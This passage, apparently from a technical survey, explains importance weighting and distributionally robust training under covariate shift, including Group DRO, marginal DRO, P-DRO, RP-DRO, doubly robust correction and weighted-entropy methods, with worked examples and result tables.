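A large neural network can classify every training record correctly, so it doesn't have to misclassify some records to get others right. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 small photographs, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights strongly affected the predictions early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear relation to the share of test images that a network classified as dogs. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on a test image's label, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting values. Using majority votes over nine runs probably raised the first figure, but it is still hard to reconcile with a lasting effect of the weights.

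The cross-entropy loss explains much of this. For a record that the network classifies correctly with a large margin m, the loss is about exp(−m). Multiplying the loss by 256 has the same effect as reducing the margin by log 256, or about 5.5, which is a big change when margins are around 1. But the network can always lower its loss by increasing all its margins, and once they are in the hundreds, a reduction of 5.5 hardly matters.

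Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that training a linear classifier on separable data converges to the boundary farthest from the nearest records, whatever the weights. The bound on the gap between the trained boundary and this limit shrinks only as 1/log t, where t is the number of training steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves it. The weights can therefore still affect the classifier a team has when it stops training. If no line separates the classes, the weights also affect the boundary that training converges to.

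Changing the weights during training, as Group DRO does, doesn't avoid the problem. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) explains why for linear regression with more coefficients than records. Each training step adds a multiple of each training input to the coefficient vector, and the weights affect only the multiples. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one vector that training can reach this way fits every outcome exactly, so any weighting that brings the training error to zero ends at that vector. In a test with six images of digits and 784 coefficients, ordinary training, importance weighting and Group DRO all reached the same coefficients. The paper extends the result to very wide neural networks.

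One remedy is to stop the network from fitting the data perfectly. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty, which discourages large coefficients, restored part of the weights' effect, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Stopping training early also preserves some of the effect. But the strength of the correction then depends on the penalty or the stopping time, and Byrd and Lipton ask how to choose these so that the weights have their intended effect. According to Zhai and colleagues, a penalty makes little difference unless it is large enough to worsen the training fit noticeably.

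Another remedy is to change the loss. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) uses one that falls as a power of the margin m, such as 1/m, instead of exponentially. Multiplying 1/m by 8 has the same effect as dividing the margin by 8, which is a large change however big the margin becomes.

The density ratio is then no longer the best weight. In an analysis where one class is τ times as common as the other in the training set and the classes are balanced in the test set, weights near τ³ on the rarer class work well, although the density ratio is τ. The cube can be explained in a simple case where all the training inputs have the same length and are at right angles to each other. The limiting classifier then gives each record a margin proportional to the cube root of its weight. A class with a tenth as many records needs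 margins ten times as large to have equal influence, so its weights must be 1,000 times as large. In experiments with neural networks, the new loss improved test accuracy by as much as 9% over weighted cross-entropy.

Nearly all this evidence concerns class-dependent weights, which correct label shift. Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated the cat-and-dog experiment with similar results, then tested covariate shift by training networks to distinguish animals from vehicles when the proportions of cats to dogs or cars to trucks differed between training and test data. Validation accuracy was about 50.3% with weights, without weights, and without any shift. Guessing would score 50%, so the networks had learned almost nothing that carried over to new images, and we can't tell from this test whether weights help.

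*A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes methods that learn the weights during training instead of estimating a density ratio. Xu and colleagues expect the influence of these weights to fade too.

A team can still use weights to evaluate a network, however closely it fits its training records. For example, the team can train without weights and use the weighted loss on held-out source records to decide when to stop.

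### Flattening and truncating the weights

For models that respond to weights, a team can apply a partial correction. Flattening replaces w(x) with w(x)^λ, where λ is between 0 and 1. Truncation lowers every weight above a limit to that limit.

In the curve example, w(x)^λ is proportional to exp(λx), so weighting by it turns the source into a normal population with mean λ. The weighted line then has slope 2λ and intercept 1 − λ². With unlimited data, its error in the target is 4(1 − λ)² + (1 − λ)⁴ higher than the best line's. The effective sample size is the number of records times exp(−λ²). The table compares several values of λ.

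| Weights | Slope of the line | Excess error in the target | Effective share of the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (λ = 0) | 0 | 5.00 | 100% |
| λ = 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.06 | 78% |
| λ = 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.37 | 61% |
| Truncated at the 90th percentile | 1.3 | 0.63 | 61% |
| Full (λ = 1) | 2.0 | 0 | 37% |

Raising the weights to the power of one half removes almost 80% of the excess error and reduces the effective sample size by only 22%. Truncating the weights does worse here than flattening them to the same effective sample size. Truncation changes the weights of only 10% of source records, but those records represent 39% of the target population. It may do better in other cases, such as when the largest weights are mostly estimation errors.

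The best λ depends on how noisy the outcomes are and how badly the model fits, which the team doesn't know. The team can choose λ from the data with importance-weighted cross-validation, which Sugiyama and colleagues proposed in 2007. The team sets aside part of the labelled source records, fits a model to the rest for each candidate λ, and computes each model's loss on the records it set aside. It repeats this with different parts and keeps the λ with the lowest average loss. The training loss uses the flattened weights w(x)^λ, but the validation loss must use the full weights w(x), because only the full weights make it an estimate of the target loss. The large weights that made training noisy therefore also make the choice of λ noisy.

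Zhang and colleagues propose averaging over several exponents instead of choosing one. They fit a linear model for each λ on a grid from 0 to 1 and combine the models with shares that add up to 1. Ideally, the shares would minimise the error in the target. Since the team can't observe that error, the method minimises

(average squared difference from the fully weighted model's predictions on the target's charts) + φ × (variance term).

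The fully weighted model is the reference because its bias vanishes in large samples, but its predictions are noisy. The variance term measures how much of this noise the combined predictions share, so it penalises copying the reference. When the model is misspecified, the criterion with φ = 2 is a nearly unbiased estimate of the target error, up to a constant. A larger φ, such as log n, favours models with small exponents, which are more stable.

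Zhang and colleagues prove that if the model is misspecified, the combination does as well in large samples as the best combination of the same candidates. If the model is correct and φ grows with n, the shares move towards ordinary least squares. Both results assume a bounded density ratio. The result for misspecified models also requires the error in the estimated weights to be small relative to the error caused by misspecification.

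They tested the method on American birth records, using 50 to 200 labelled records from 2016 to predict birth weights in 2024. The table shows how much each method's squared error exceeded that of the best method in the same draw, averaged over 1,000 draws, in hundredths of a square kilogram.

| Method | 50 records | 100 records | 150 records | 200 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 1.12 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
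| Full weights | 1.42 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Weights truncated at the 90th percentile | 1.42 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| One exponent, chosen by weighted cross-validation | 1.10 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Average over exponents (φ = log n) | 1.03 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

Full weighting was worse than no weighting at every sample size, and truncation barely helped. Averaging was always best, but it beat no weighting by at most about 0.001 square kilograms, which is tiny compared with the variance in birth weight of roughly 0.3. In simulations with a misspecified model, ordinary least squares did well when there were few records and the outcomes were noisy. Stronger corrections became more competitive as the noise fell.

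### Predicting the missing outcomes

A team can avoid weights by fitting an outcome model to the source records and running it on the target's charts. The average of its predictions estimates the target's average outcome. But errors in the outcome model carry over into the estimate, and the model is likely to be least accurate where the source has few records.

Predicted outcomes, or pseudo-labels, can also stand in for target labels when a team compares prediction models. Weill and Wang (2026), in *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs*, use them to choose how strongly to smooth a flexible model. Such a model needs a smoothing penalty even when it can represent the true relation, so the optimality of maximum likelihood doesn't determine how much to smooth. The best penalty for the source may smooth too much or too little where target patients are common.

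Their method has four steps:

1. Split the labelled source records at random into two halves.
2. Use one half to train candidate models with different penalties, and the other half to train a separate outcome model with a very small penalty.
3. Run the outcome model on the target's charts to get pseudo-labels.
4. Keep the candidate whose predictions have the smallest loss against the pseudo-labels.

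The pseudo-labels for a yes-or-no outcome are probabilities, and rounding them to 0 or 1 would distort the comparison between candidates. Suppose a patient has a 60% chance of the outcome. A candidate that predicts 60% has an expected cross-entropy loss of 0.67, and one that predicts 99% has a loss of 1.85. If the team rounds the pseudo-label to 1, the losses become 0.51 and 0.01, so the overconfident candidate now has the lower loss.

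Weill and Wang recommend a small penalty in the outcome model, about 1/n or in practice the smallest penalty on the list. This makes the pseudo-labels noisy, but the error in comparing two candidates is the average, over the target's charts, of the pseudo-label's error multiplied by the difference between the candidates' scores. Erratic errors largely cancel in this average, while systematic errors from too much smoothing do not.

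They prove that the method adapts to an unknown covariate shift without estimating a density ratio. This extends Wang's 2026 result for squared error to logistic and Poisson regression. In their experiments on synthetic and real data, the method did better than both tuning on the source alone and importance weighting. The method still assumes covariate shift, and the proofs assume that the model class contains the true relation. Each candidate is trained on only half of the labelled records.

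The simplest outcome model gives each target chart the outcome of the nearest source record. Lang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Minimum Wasserstein distance estimator under covariate shift*, show that this is also a form of weighting. With 1,000 source records and 500 target charts, a source record that is the nearest one to 3 charts has a weight of 1,000 × 3/500 = 6. Of all possible weights, these bring the source inputs closest to the target inputs, measured by how far the records would have to move to turn one sample into the other.

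The method needs no settings, but it still suffers from the curse of dimensionality. For the basic version, Lang and colleagues assume that the average squared distance to the nearest source record is much smaller than 1/n. This average is about n^(−2/d) for inputs spread over d dimensions, so the assumption holds for one continuous input and fails for two or more.

### The doubly robust correction

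Using weights to correct an outcome model's errors gives a doubly robust estimator, which is right in large samples if either the weights or the outcome model is right. The derivation below follows *Automatic Debiased Machine Learning for Covariate Shifts* (Chernozhukov, Newey and colleagues, 2023).

Let g(x) be the true average outcome for inputs x, and ĝ(x) the outcome model's estimate of it. The team wants the target average E_q[g(x)]. Averaging ĝ over the target's charts leaves an error of E_q[g(x) − ĝ(x)]. The target has no outcomes from which to estimate this error, but the importance-weighting identity moves it to the source:

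E_q[g(x) − ĝ(x)] = E_p[w(x)(g(x) − ĝ(x))] = E_p[w(x)(y − ĝ(x))].

The last step uses the fact that y averages g(x) among source records with inputs x. The right-hand side contains only source outcomes, so the team can estimate it with an estimated ratio ŵ. Adding it to the first average gives

(1/m) Σ ĝ(x′ⱼ) + (1/n) Σ ŵ(xᵢ)(yᵢ − ĝ(xᵢ)),

where the x′ⱼ are the m target charts and the (xᵢ, yᵢ) are the n source records. If ŵ and ĝ come from separate data, the expected value of this estimate differs from the truth by

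E_q[ĝ − g] + E_p[ŵ(g − ĝ)] = −E_p[(ŵ − w)(ĝ − g)].

The bias is the average product of the errors in ŵ and ĝ, so it is zero if either function is exactly right. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it is at most the product of their root-mean-square errors.

In the age-band example, suppose the outcome occurs in 10% of young patients and 30% of old ones, so the true rate in the target is 0.22. The outcome model wrongly predicts 20% for old patients, and the estimated weights are 0.6 for young patients and 2.6 for old ones instead of 0.5 and 3. The outcome model alone gives 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the weights alone give 0.204. Adding the correction, 0.2 × 2.6 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.052, to the outcome model's estimate gives 0.212. The remaining error of 0.008 is the product of the weight error (0.4) and the prediction error (0.1) for old patients, multiplied by their 20% share of the source.

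The correction works badly if the team computes it on the records that trained the outcome model. A network that fits those records perfectly has yᵢ − ĝ(xᵢ) = 0 on every record, so the correction is zero even if the network is badly wrong for new patients. To solve this, the team uses cross-fitting. It divides the source records into, say, five parts, fits ŵ and ĝ on four of them, and computes the correction on the fifth. It repeats this with each part held out once and averages the results.

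Chernozhukov and colleagues estimate the ratio with the same loss as least-squares importance fitting. Their version also finds the appropriate weights for other quantities, such as the average effect of a treatment in the target population, without a separate formula for each.

Large weights still add noise. With plenty of target charts, the variance of the estimate is about E_p[w² Var(y|x)]/n. In the age-band example this is 0.40/n, compared with 0.51/n for weighting alone. The outcome model removes the variance from differences between age bands, but not the noise in individual outcomes.

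### The correction in conditional Group DRO

Conditional Group DRO, which guards against the worst mixture of the groups' outcome patterns on the target's own inputs, applies this correction once per group. For a linear classifier and a yes-or-no outcome, the method needs the target average of gₖ(x)x for each group k, where gₖ(x) is the probability of the outcome in that group. Guo and colleagues estimate it by

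(1/m) Σ ĝₖ(x′ⱼ)x′ⱼ + (1/nₖ) Σ ŵₖ(xᵢ)(yᵢ − ĝₖ(xᵢ))xᵢ.

The first sum runs over the target's charts, which all groups share. The second runs over the nₖ records of group k and uses that group's outcome model and density ratio. The team then puts these averages into the minimax problem and solves it. The correction matters because a biased estimate for one group could make the wrong group look worst, and training would then guard against the wrong outcomes.

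Guo and colleagues require, for every group,

(root-mean-square relative error of ŵₖ) × (root-mean-square error of ĝₖ) ≪ n^(−1/2),

where n is the number of records in the smallest group. The symbol ≪ means that the left side becomes negligible compared with the right as n grows. The threshold is n^(−1/2) because that is the typical sampling error of an average over n records. If the bias is much smaller, the estimate behaves almost as if the team knew both functions exactly.

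With 10,000 records, the sampling error is about 0.01 in suitable units. If the estimated density ratio and the outcome model each have an error of 0.1, the product of their errors is also 0.01, which is too large to ignore. Errors of 0.05 each give a product of 0.0025, and so do errors of 0.25 and 0.01. A poor estimate of the density ratio is therefore acceptable if the outcome model is very good, and vice versa.

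When the condition and the paper's other assumptions hold, the error in the final classifier's coefficients is of order √(d/n), where d is the number of inputs and n is the number of records. With 20 inputs and 10,000 records, that is about 0.045, ignoring constants. A simpler argument gives only (d/n)^(1/4), or about 0.21, because more than one mixture of groups can be the worst case. Guo and colleagues get the better rate by comparing the problem with a quadratic approximation to it.

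Even then, the usual confidence intervals for the coefficients can be wrong when the groups have nearly the same outcome patterns, which makes the worst mixture unstable, or when one group receives all the weight. Guo and colleagues instead construct intervals from many slightly perturbed versions of the problem.

### How many inputs the product condition allows

The product condition sounds mild, because it lets both functions converge more slowly than n^(−1/2). But with many inputs, both may converge too slowly even for this. Suppose the density ratio and the outcome probability each have two derivatives, and the team estimates both at the best possible rate for such functions. From the section on density estimation, the squared error is then about n^(−4/(4+d)), so the root-mean-square error is n^(−2/(4+d)). The product of the two errors is n^(−4/(4+d)), and the condition requires

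4/(4 + d) > 1/2, which means d < 4.

At d = 4 the product is exactly of order n^(−1/2), so the bias doesn't become negligible. The table shows the product for 10,000 records with all constants set to one. The last two columns show the product divided by the sampling error n^(−1/2).

| Inputs | Error of each function | Product of the errors | Product / sampling error, 10,000 records | Product / sampling error, 1 million records |
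|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.0006 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 7 | 19 |
| 48 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 49 | 345 |

With more than four inputs, the possible bias grows relative to the sampling error as records are added, because the sampling error shrinks faster. Confidence intervals that account only for sampling error can then become less reliable as the data grow.

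Smoother functions allow more inputs. If both functions have b derivatives, the condition becomes b > d/2, so 48 inputs would require more than 24 derivatives. Extra unlabelled records also help, since estimating the ratio requires no outcomes. If the team has n labelled source records but n² unlabelled inputs from each population, then by the same arithmetic, two derivatives are enough for up to seven inputs. With 1,000 labelled records, the team would need a million unlabelled ones from each population.

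The condition on the estimation errors is easiest to meet when either the density ratio or the outcome model has a simple form. If log w(x) is linear in a fixed number of inputs, logistic regression typically estimates the ratio with an error of order n^(−1/2), and the outcome model then only has to converge to the truth, however slowly. Likewise, if the outcome follows a simple parametric model, the estimated ratio only has to converge, even if the true ratio is complicated. Guo and colleagues' two-group simulation used simple forms for both functions, so it did not test the method where the condition is hard to meet.

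The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The bias is the average over patients of the product of the two errors, so it can be much smaller than the product of their root-mean-square values if the errors are unrelated. A team can't rely on this, because both functions are hardest to estimate for patients who are rare in the source.

The correction can still improve the estimate when the condition fails. With ten inputs and 10,000 records, the outcome model alone has an error of up to about 0.27 under these assumptions, and the correction lowers the limit on the bias to 0.07. The estimate may then be good enough for training a model, even though the team can't give it a trustworthy confidence interval. In conditional Group DRO, however, the limit applies to each group separately, so a single hospital with unusual patients can distort the choice of the worst case.

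## Robust training without a separate model of the inputs

A team can train a robust model without first estimating a density ratio, but it usually has to learn some other function of all the inputs, which can take as much data. The table compares four approaches. Marginal DRO guards against poor performance on any large enough subpopulation of the source. Learned adversaries are second neural networks trained to find examples on which the main model does badly. Weighted-entropy training encourages confident predictions on the target's charts. Multicalibration corrects an outcome model in advance for a class of possible shifts.

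| Method | Data needed from the target | What the team estimates | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal DRO | None | The expected loss at each x, indirectly | The loss in every subpopulation above a chosen size |
| Learned adversaries | None | A density or a ratio over inputs and outcomes together | No guarantee |
| Weighted entropy | Unlabelled inputs | A ratio, trained alongside the classifier | The target loss, if no predicted probability is far too low |
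| Multicalibration | Unlabelled inputs, after training | An outcome model that passes many tests | The target's average outcome |

### The worst subpopulation above a given size

In *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020) consider a team with labelled records from one source and no data from the target. The team chooses a minimum share α₀, and the uncertainty set contains the input distribution of every subpopulation that makes up at least that share of the source. The distribution of y given x stays fixed. Equivalently, the set allows every covariate shift whose density ratio is at most 1/α₀.

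Let m(x) again be the model's expected loss for patients with inputs x. Training solves

min over f of max over q of E_q[m(x)], where q(x)/p(x) ≤ 1/α₀ at every x.

The worst subpopulation consists of the patients with the highest expected loss, up to a share α₀ of the source. Its loss has a second form that doesn't mention q:

worst-case loss = min over η of { E_p[max(m(x) − η, 0)]/α₀ + η }.

The best η is the cutoff between the worst-off patients and the rest. In finance this quantity is known as conditional value at risk.

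In the age-band example, the expected loss is 0.1 for young patients and 0.3 for old ones, who make up 20% of the source. With α₀ = 1/3, the worst subpopulation is a third of the source and includes all the old patients, so it is 60% old and has a loss of 0.22. The formula gives the same result at η = 0.1, since 3 × 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.22. This subpopulation happens to have the same age mix as the target in that example, so the team finds the right loss without seeing any charts from the target. With α₀ = 0.4, the worst-case loss would be too low, at 0.20.

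Small shifts in many inputs can make any reasonable α₀ too large. When ten inputs each shift by 0.5, 41% of target patients have weights above 5, the limit for α₀ = 0.2, so the set for that α₀ doesn't contain the target.

### Bad luck and bad predictions

Many robust methods take the worst case over inputs and outcomes together, which Duchi and colleagues call joint DRO. The formula is the same, but it uses each record's actual loss instead of the expected loss m(x). The worst subpopulation can then consist of patients who simply had unlucky outcomes.

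Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, and the model is wrong for 10% of young patients, 30% of old patients and 14% of the source overall. With α₀ = 1/3, joint DRO places all the errors in the worst third of the source and gets a loss of 0.42, compared with 0.22 for marginal DRO. If α₀ is 0.14 or less, the worst-case loss is 1, because the set includes a population containing only patients for whom the model is wrong. Covariate shift could produce such a population only if it were possible to tell from the inputs alone which predictions would be wrong.

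Duchi and colleagues illustrate the effect on training by fitting a straight line through the origin. In 15% of their records, x lies between −1 and 0 and the outcome is exactly |x|. In the other 85%, x lies between 0 and 1 and the outcome is x plus a lot of noise. Ordinary training fits the larger group and has an average error of 1 on the smaller one. Joint DRO also concentrates on the larger group, because noise gives many of its points a high loss. Marginal DRO concentrates on the inputs where the line fits badly, regardless of noise.

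### The number of inputs still matters

Marginal DRO needs no density ratio, but m(x) is a function of all the input variables, and a hospital sees each patient's outcome only once, so each patient provides only one noisy observation of m(x). The problem would be much easier with several outcomes at the same x, such as ratings of the same item by several people. With r outcomes at each of n values of x, the error in estimating a given model's worst-case loss is of order 1/√min(r, n), regardless of the number of input variables.

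For this case, Duchi and colleagues rewrite the average excess loss as a search over selection functions h, which take values between 0 and 1:

E_p[max(m(x) − η, 0)] = max over h of E_p[h(x)(ℓ(f(x), y) − η)].

The right-hand side uses only observed losses. The best h is 1 where m(x) exceeds η and 0 elsewhere. But if no two patients have identical inputs, an unrestricted h can equal 1 on just the individual records with high losses, which turns marginal DRO into joint DRO. Duchi and colleagues therefore require h to be smooth, so that similar patients get similar values, and a constant L limits how quickly h may change. At L = 0, every patient gets the same value and the method becomes ordinary training, while as L grows, the method approaches joint DRO.

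They also replace the average excess loss with a larger quantity that is easier to estimate, (E_p[max(m(x) − η, 0)^k])^(1/k), where the exponent k is above 1 and at most 2. If losses are bounded and change smoothly with the inputs, the trained model's loss in the worst subpopulation is then, with high probability, at most the best achievable value of this larger objective plus a term of order

n^(−(k−1)/(d+1)).

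With k = 2 and ten inputs, the term falls as n^(−1/11), so halving it takes 2¹¹ = 2,048 times as much data. With 48 inputs, it takes 2⁴⁹ (about 560 trillion) times as much. Density estimation converges only slightly more slowly. For ten inputs and a density with one bounded derivative, the typical error falls as n^(−1/12), so halving it takes 4,096 times as much data. A smaller k brings the objective closer to the true worst-case loss but slows convergence. At k = 1.5, halving the term for ten inputs takes about 4 million times as much data.

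Duchi and colleagues expect the method to do better in practice than the slow rate suggests, because that rate applies only to the error from overstating the larger objective. Their estimate can understate the objective by an error of order n^(−1/4) at most, for any number of inputs, and halving that error takes only 16 times as much data. The method is therefore unlikely to make a model look much safer than it is. This is a conjecture about why the method works, and an estimate that is too high can still lead training to the wrong model. Joint DRO also gives an upper bound, and converges quickly, but the bound is often too loose to be useful.

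### Experiments with marginal DRO

In simulations based on the straight-line problem, Duchi and colleagues added up to 49 inputs that had no effect on the outcome. They trained with α₀ = 0.3 and measured the loss on the worst 5% of the population. With up to ten inputs and about 500 records or more, marginal DRO did substantially better than ordinary training and joint DRO. With 50 inputs, it did worse than joint DRO at 100 records, but better than both other methods above 1,000 records.

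These results are far better than the theory suggests, but the simulation was favourable in two ways. Only one input affected the outcome, so the expected loss was a simple function. Duchi and colleagues also chose L using 1,000 held-out inputs with 100 repeated outcomes each, which patient records can't provide. However, L didn't need to be chosen very precisely, since marginal DRO beat joint DRO for values of L spanning several orders of magnitude.

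They also tested the method on real data, first by predicting how similar people judge two words to be. Ordinary training did little better than guessing on the worst 5% or so of word pairs. Joint DRO cut that error by nearly half, and marginal DRO reduced it further. They then trained models on 1,500 red wines and used them to predict the quality ratings of white wines. Marginal DRO had the lowest loss on white wines overall and on their hardest subgroups, although white wines are not a subpopulation of red wines and the theory doesn't cover them.

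The gains were smaller on COMPAS, a data set for predicting whether convicted people will reoffend. Duchi and colleagues split the test data in seven ways, for example by sex or race, and recorded the error rate of the worse group in each split. Ordinary training had error rates of about 38% in six splits and 45% in the seventh, which separated young people from the rest. With the better of two reported values of L, marginal DRO lowered the error rate by 1.1 to 2.6 percentage points in the six splits and raised it by 0.4 in the seventh. Joint DRO raised it in every split, by up to 10.9 points.

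Duchi and colleagues also extend marginal DRO to allow for an unrecorded cause of the outcome, assuming this cause changes the expected loss by at most δ at any x. With δ = 0 the method is ordinary marginal DRO, and with a very large δ it becomes joint DRO. The team has to choose δ from outside knowledge, because its records don't include the cause.

### A generative model as the adversary

Another way to restrict the worst case is to make it the output of a neural network. Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2021), in *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, introduced P-DRO, in which the classifier trains against a generative model of the data. For text, the generative model is a language model that assigns a probability to each text and its label. Training works as follows:

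1. Train a generative model q₀ on the source data as a stand-in for the unknown source density. Start the adversary q as a copy of q₀.
2. Draw a batch of training examples and compute the classifier's loss on each.
3. Update the classifier to reduce the average of (q/q₀) × loss.
4. Update the adversary to assign higher probability to examples with high losses, weighting each example by exp(loss/τ), where τ is a setting.

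The classifier trains only on real examples, so it can't learn errors from examples the adversary generates. P-DRO requires a full model of the data, with usable density values, but Michel and colleagues report that a mediocre generative model is good enough. One likely reason is that the adversary starts as a copy of q₀, so errors the two models share cancel in the ratio of their densities.

Maximising the loss directly is unstable, so the fourth step uses a rough substitute. In a small test problem with two groups, direct maximisation left worst-group accuracy at 50%, no better than ordinary training. Limiting the adversary's distance from the source raised it to 58%, and the substitute raised it to 64%.

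The team also has to decide when to stop training, and average accuracy is a poor guide. Michel and colleagues save the adversaries from different stages of training, test each version of the classifier against all of them, and keep the version with the lowest worst-case loss. On their main test set, this rule gave a worst-group validation accuracy of 32%, compared with 0% when stopping by average accuracy and 51% when stopping by the accuracy of the true worst group.

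### Training only a ratio

A year later, the same researchers removed the generative model. Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios*, describe RP-DRO, which trains a network to output a score g(x, y) for each example. Within a batch, example i gets the weight

rᵢ = exp(g(xᵢ, yᵢ)) / Σ exp(g(xⱼ, yⱼ)).

The classifier and the adversary then take simultaneous steps on the objective

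Σ rᵢ ℓᵢ − τ Σ rᵢ log rᵢ,

with the classifier reducing it and the adversary increasing it. The second term favours even weights, and its strength τ is the only new setting to tune. The adversary can be an ordinary classifier network, so the method also suits images, for which density models were too slow in their preliminary tests.

Dividing each weight by the batch total makes the weights in a batch add up to 1 without a pass through the whole data set, but an example's weight then depends on the other examples in its batch. With a batch size of 1, every example gets the same weight and the method reduces to ordinary training. In tests, batches of 16 or more worked well.

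One dataset, BiasedSST, contains film reviews to be classified as positive or negative. The researchers added "so," to the start of 95% of the negative training reviews and 5% of the positive ones, so a classifier can wrongly learn to treat the prefix as a sign of a negative review. They measured accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of label and prefix the classifier handled worst. Another dataset, FDCL18, contains about 100,000 tweets labelled as hateful, abusive, normal or spam, with groups defined by label and English dialect. The table gives accuracy as a percentage.

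| Method | BiasedSST, worst group | BiasedSST, average | FDCL18, worst group | FDCL18, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.15 | 95.09 | 19.57 | 81.56 |
| Joint DRO with a limit on KL divergence | 28.11 | 92.45 | 17.54 | 81.20 |
| P-DRO | 34.98 | 84.21 | 30.25 | 79.91 |
| RP-DRO | 50.70 | 86.60 | 53.52 | 76.62 |
| Group DRO with the true groups | 67.71 | 77.91 | 55.23 | 72.43 |

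RP-DRO nearly matched Group DRO on the tweets without group labels, though both lost some average accuracy. On a smaller set of 25,000 tweets, P-DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 53% to 69% with no loss of average accuracy. Group labels helped more with images. On Waterbirds, the bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, worst-group accuracy was 68% for ordinary training, 73% for RP-DRO and 86% for Group DRO. For classifying hair colour in photographs of celebrities, it was 40% for ordinary training, 56% for RP-DRO and 89% for Group DRO.

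Part of the difference on FDCL18 comes from how the researchers chose the final model. When they used group labels in the validation data to decide when to stop training and which settings to use, worst-group accuracy rose from 20% to 34% with ordinary training and from 30% to 48% with P-DRO. A team that can label groups in a small validation set therefore gains a lot even without a robust training method.

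### Nothing enforces covariate shift

Both adversaries take the outcome as well as the inputs, so they can change the distribution of y given x. This matters little for BiasedSST, because the words of a film review nearly determine its label. It matters more when outcomes are noisy, since the adversary can then put more weight on mislabelled examples. When Michel and colleagues gave each training label a 10% chance of being replaced by a random one, joint DRO methods lost about 20 points of average accuracy and RP-DRO about 5.

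They attribute this resilience to the simultaneous updates, which give the adversary no time to single out noisy examples. In a small test, letting the adversary take extra steps between classifier updates lowered worst-group accuracy, especially for larger adversaries. RP-DRO therefore works partly because its adversary fails to find the worst case, so it is hard to say which target populations the trained classifier is safe for.

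A team could enforce covariate shift by giving the adversary only x. Michel and colleagues do this in the 2021 paper's small test problem, which has two inputs and a simple normal adversary. With many inputs, a large network could still pick out individual records by their unique values of x, as an unrestricted h can in marginal DRO, so the team would again have to limit how quickly the weights change between similar patients.

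### Adversaries that generate new cases

More recent work returns to generative models and lets the adversary create examples instead of only reweighting existing ones. *Flow-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) trains a normalising flow to produce the worst-case distribution within a limited Wasserstein distance (how far the examples have to move) of the data. Because earlier methods mostly produced discrete worst-case distributions, *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Iterative Algorithms in Continuous Probability Spaces* (2024) develops iterative algorithms to find continuous ones.

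Wen and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, search for the worst case among the distributions that a diffusion model can represent, including some that extend beyond the range of the original data. They prove that their algorithm converges to a stationary point, where small changes no longer help, but which may not be the best solution. Zhang, Li and Jin (2026), in *Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, need only samples from their generators, not density values, because they compare distributions with the Sinkhorn divergence, a smoothed transport distance that can be estimated from samples. Their generators are conditional, so the adversary changes what may happen in a given situation but not how common each situation is.

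When a method creates new cases, the source doesn't have to contain every kind of patient in the target. But the generator has to extrapolate outcomes for the kinds of patients the source lacks. These methods also require training a generative model of the data, although the model is easier to use because samples from it can be enough.

### Weighted entropy

A team with some unlabelled charts from the target population can use them in training without first estimating a density ratio. Havaldar, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness under Covariate Shift*, propose a method for this setting that also aims to treat two protected groups fairly. They focus particularly on asymmetric covariate shift, where the inputs shift in one group but not the other. For example, the source data may cover the majority group well but include only one kind of patient from a minority.

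Their method rests on an upper bound for the target loss. Let H(x) be the entropy of the classifier's prediction, which is high when the predicted probability is near 50% and zero when the classifier is certain. Let ε be a number such that the true probability of each outcome is never more than ε times the predicted one. Then, for the cross-entropy loss,

target loss ≤ source loss + ε E_q[exp(−p(x)/q(x)) H(x)].

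The proof starts from the target loss minus the source loss, which equals E_q[(1 − p(x)/q(x)) m(x)]. Since 1 − t is at most exp(−t), this difference is at most E_q[exp(−p(x)/q(x)) m(x)]. The expected cross-entropy m(x) is at most ε H(x), because replacing true probabilities with predicted ones changes each term by at most a factor of ε.

Suppose the classifier's probabilities in the age-band example are exactly right, so ε = 1 and the entropy equals the expected loss. The factor exp(−p(x)/q(x)) is 0.14 for young patients, whose weight is 0.5, and 0.72 for old patients, whose weight is 3. The bound is 0.14 + 0.4 × 0.14 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.72 × 0.3 = 0.27, compared with a true target loss of 0.22. The factor never exceeds 1, so a very large weight can't dominate the average.

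Minimising the bound pushes the classifier towards confident predictions where target patients are common and source patients are rare. Robust bias-aware prediction, described in the section on overlap, instead moves those predictions towards 50%. The bound justifies the added confidence only if ε stays small. If the true probability of an outcome is 50% and the classifier predicts 1%, ε must be at least 50. Havaldar and colleagues treat ε as a fixed setting and first train the classifier on source data alone to keep the true ε small. Later training can still reduce the entropy term while the true ε rises, and the quantity it minimises would then no longer be an upper bound.

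The method replaces p(x)/q(x) with a second network F(x). The classifier minimises the bound and F maximises it, under two conditions that the true ratio always satisfies:

target average of F(x) = 1, and source average of 1/F(x) = 1.

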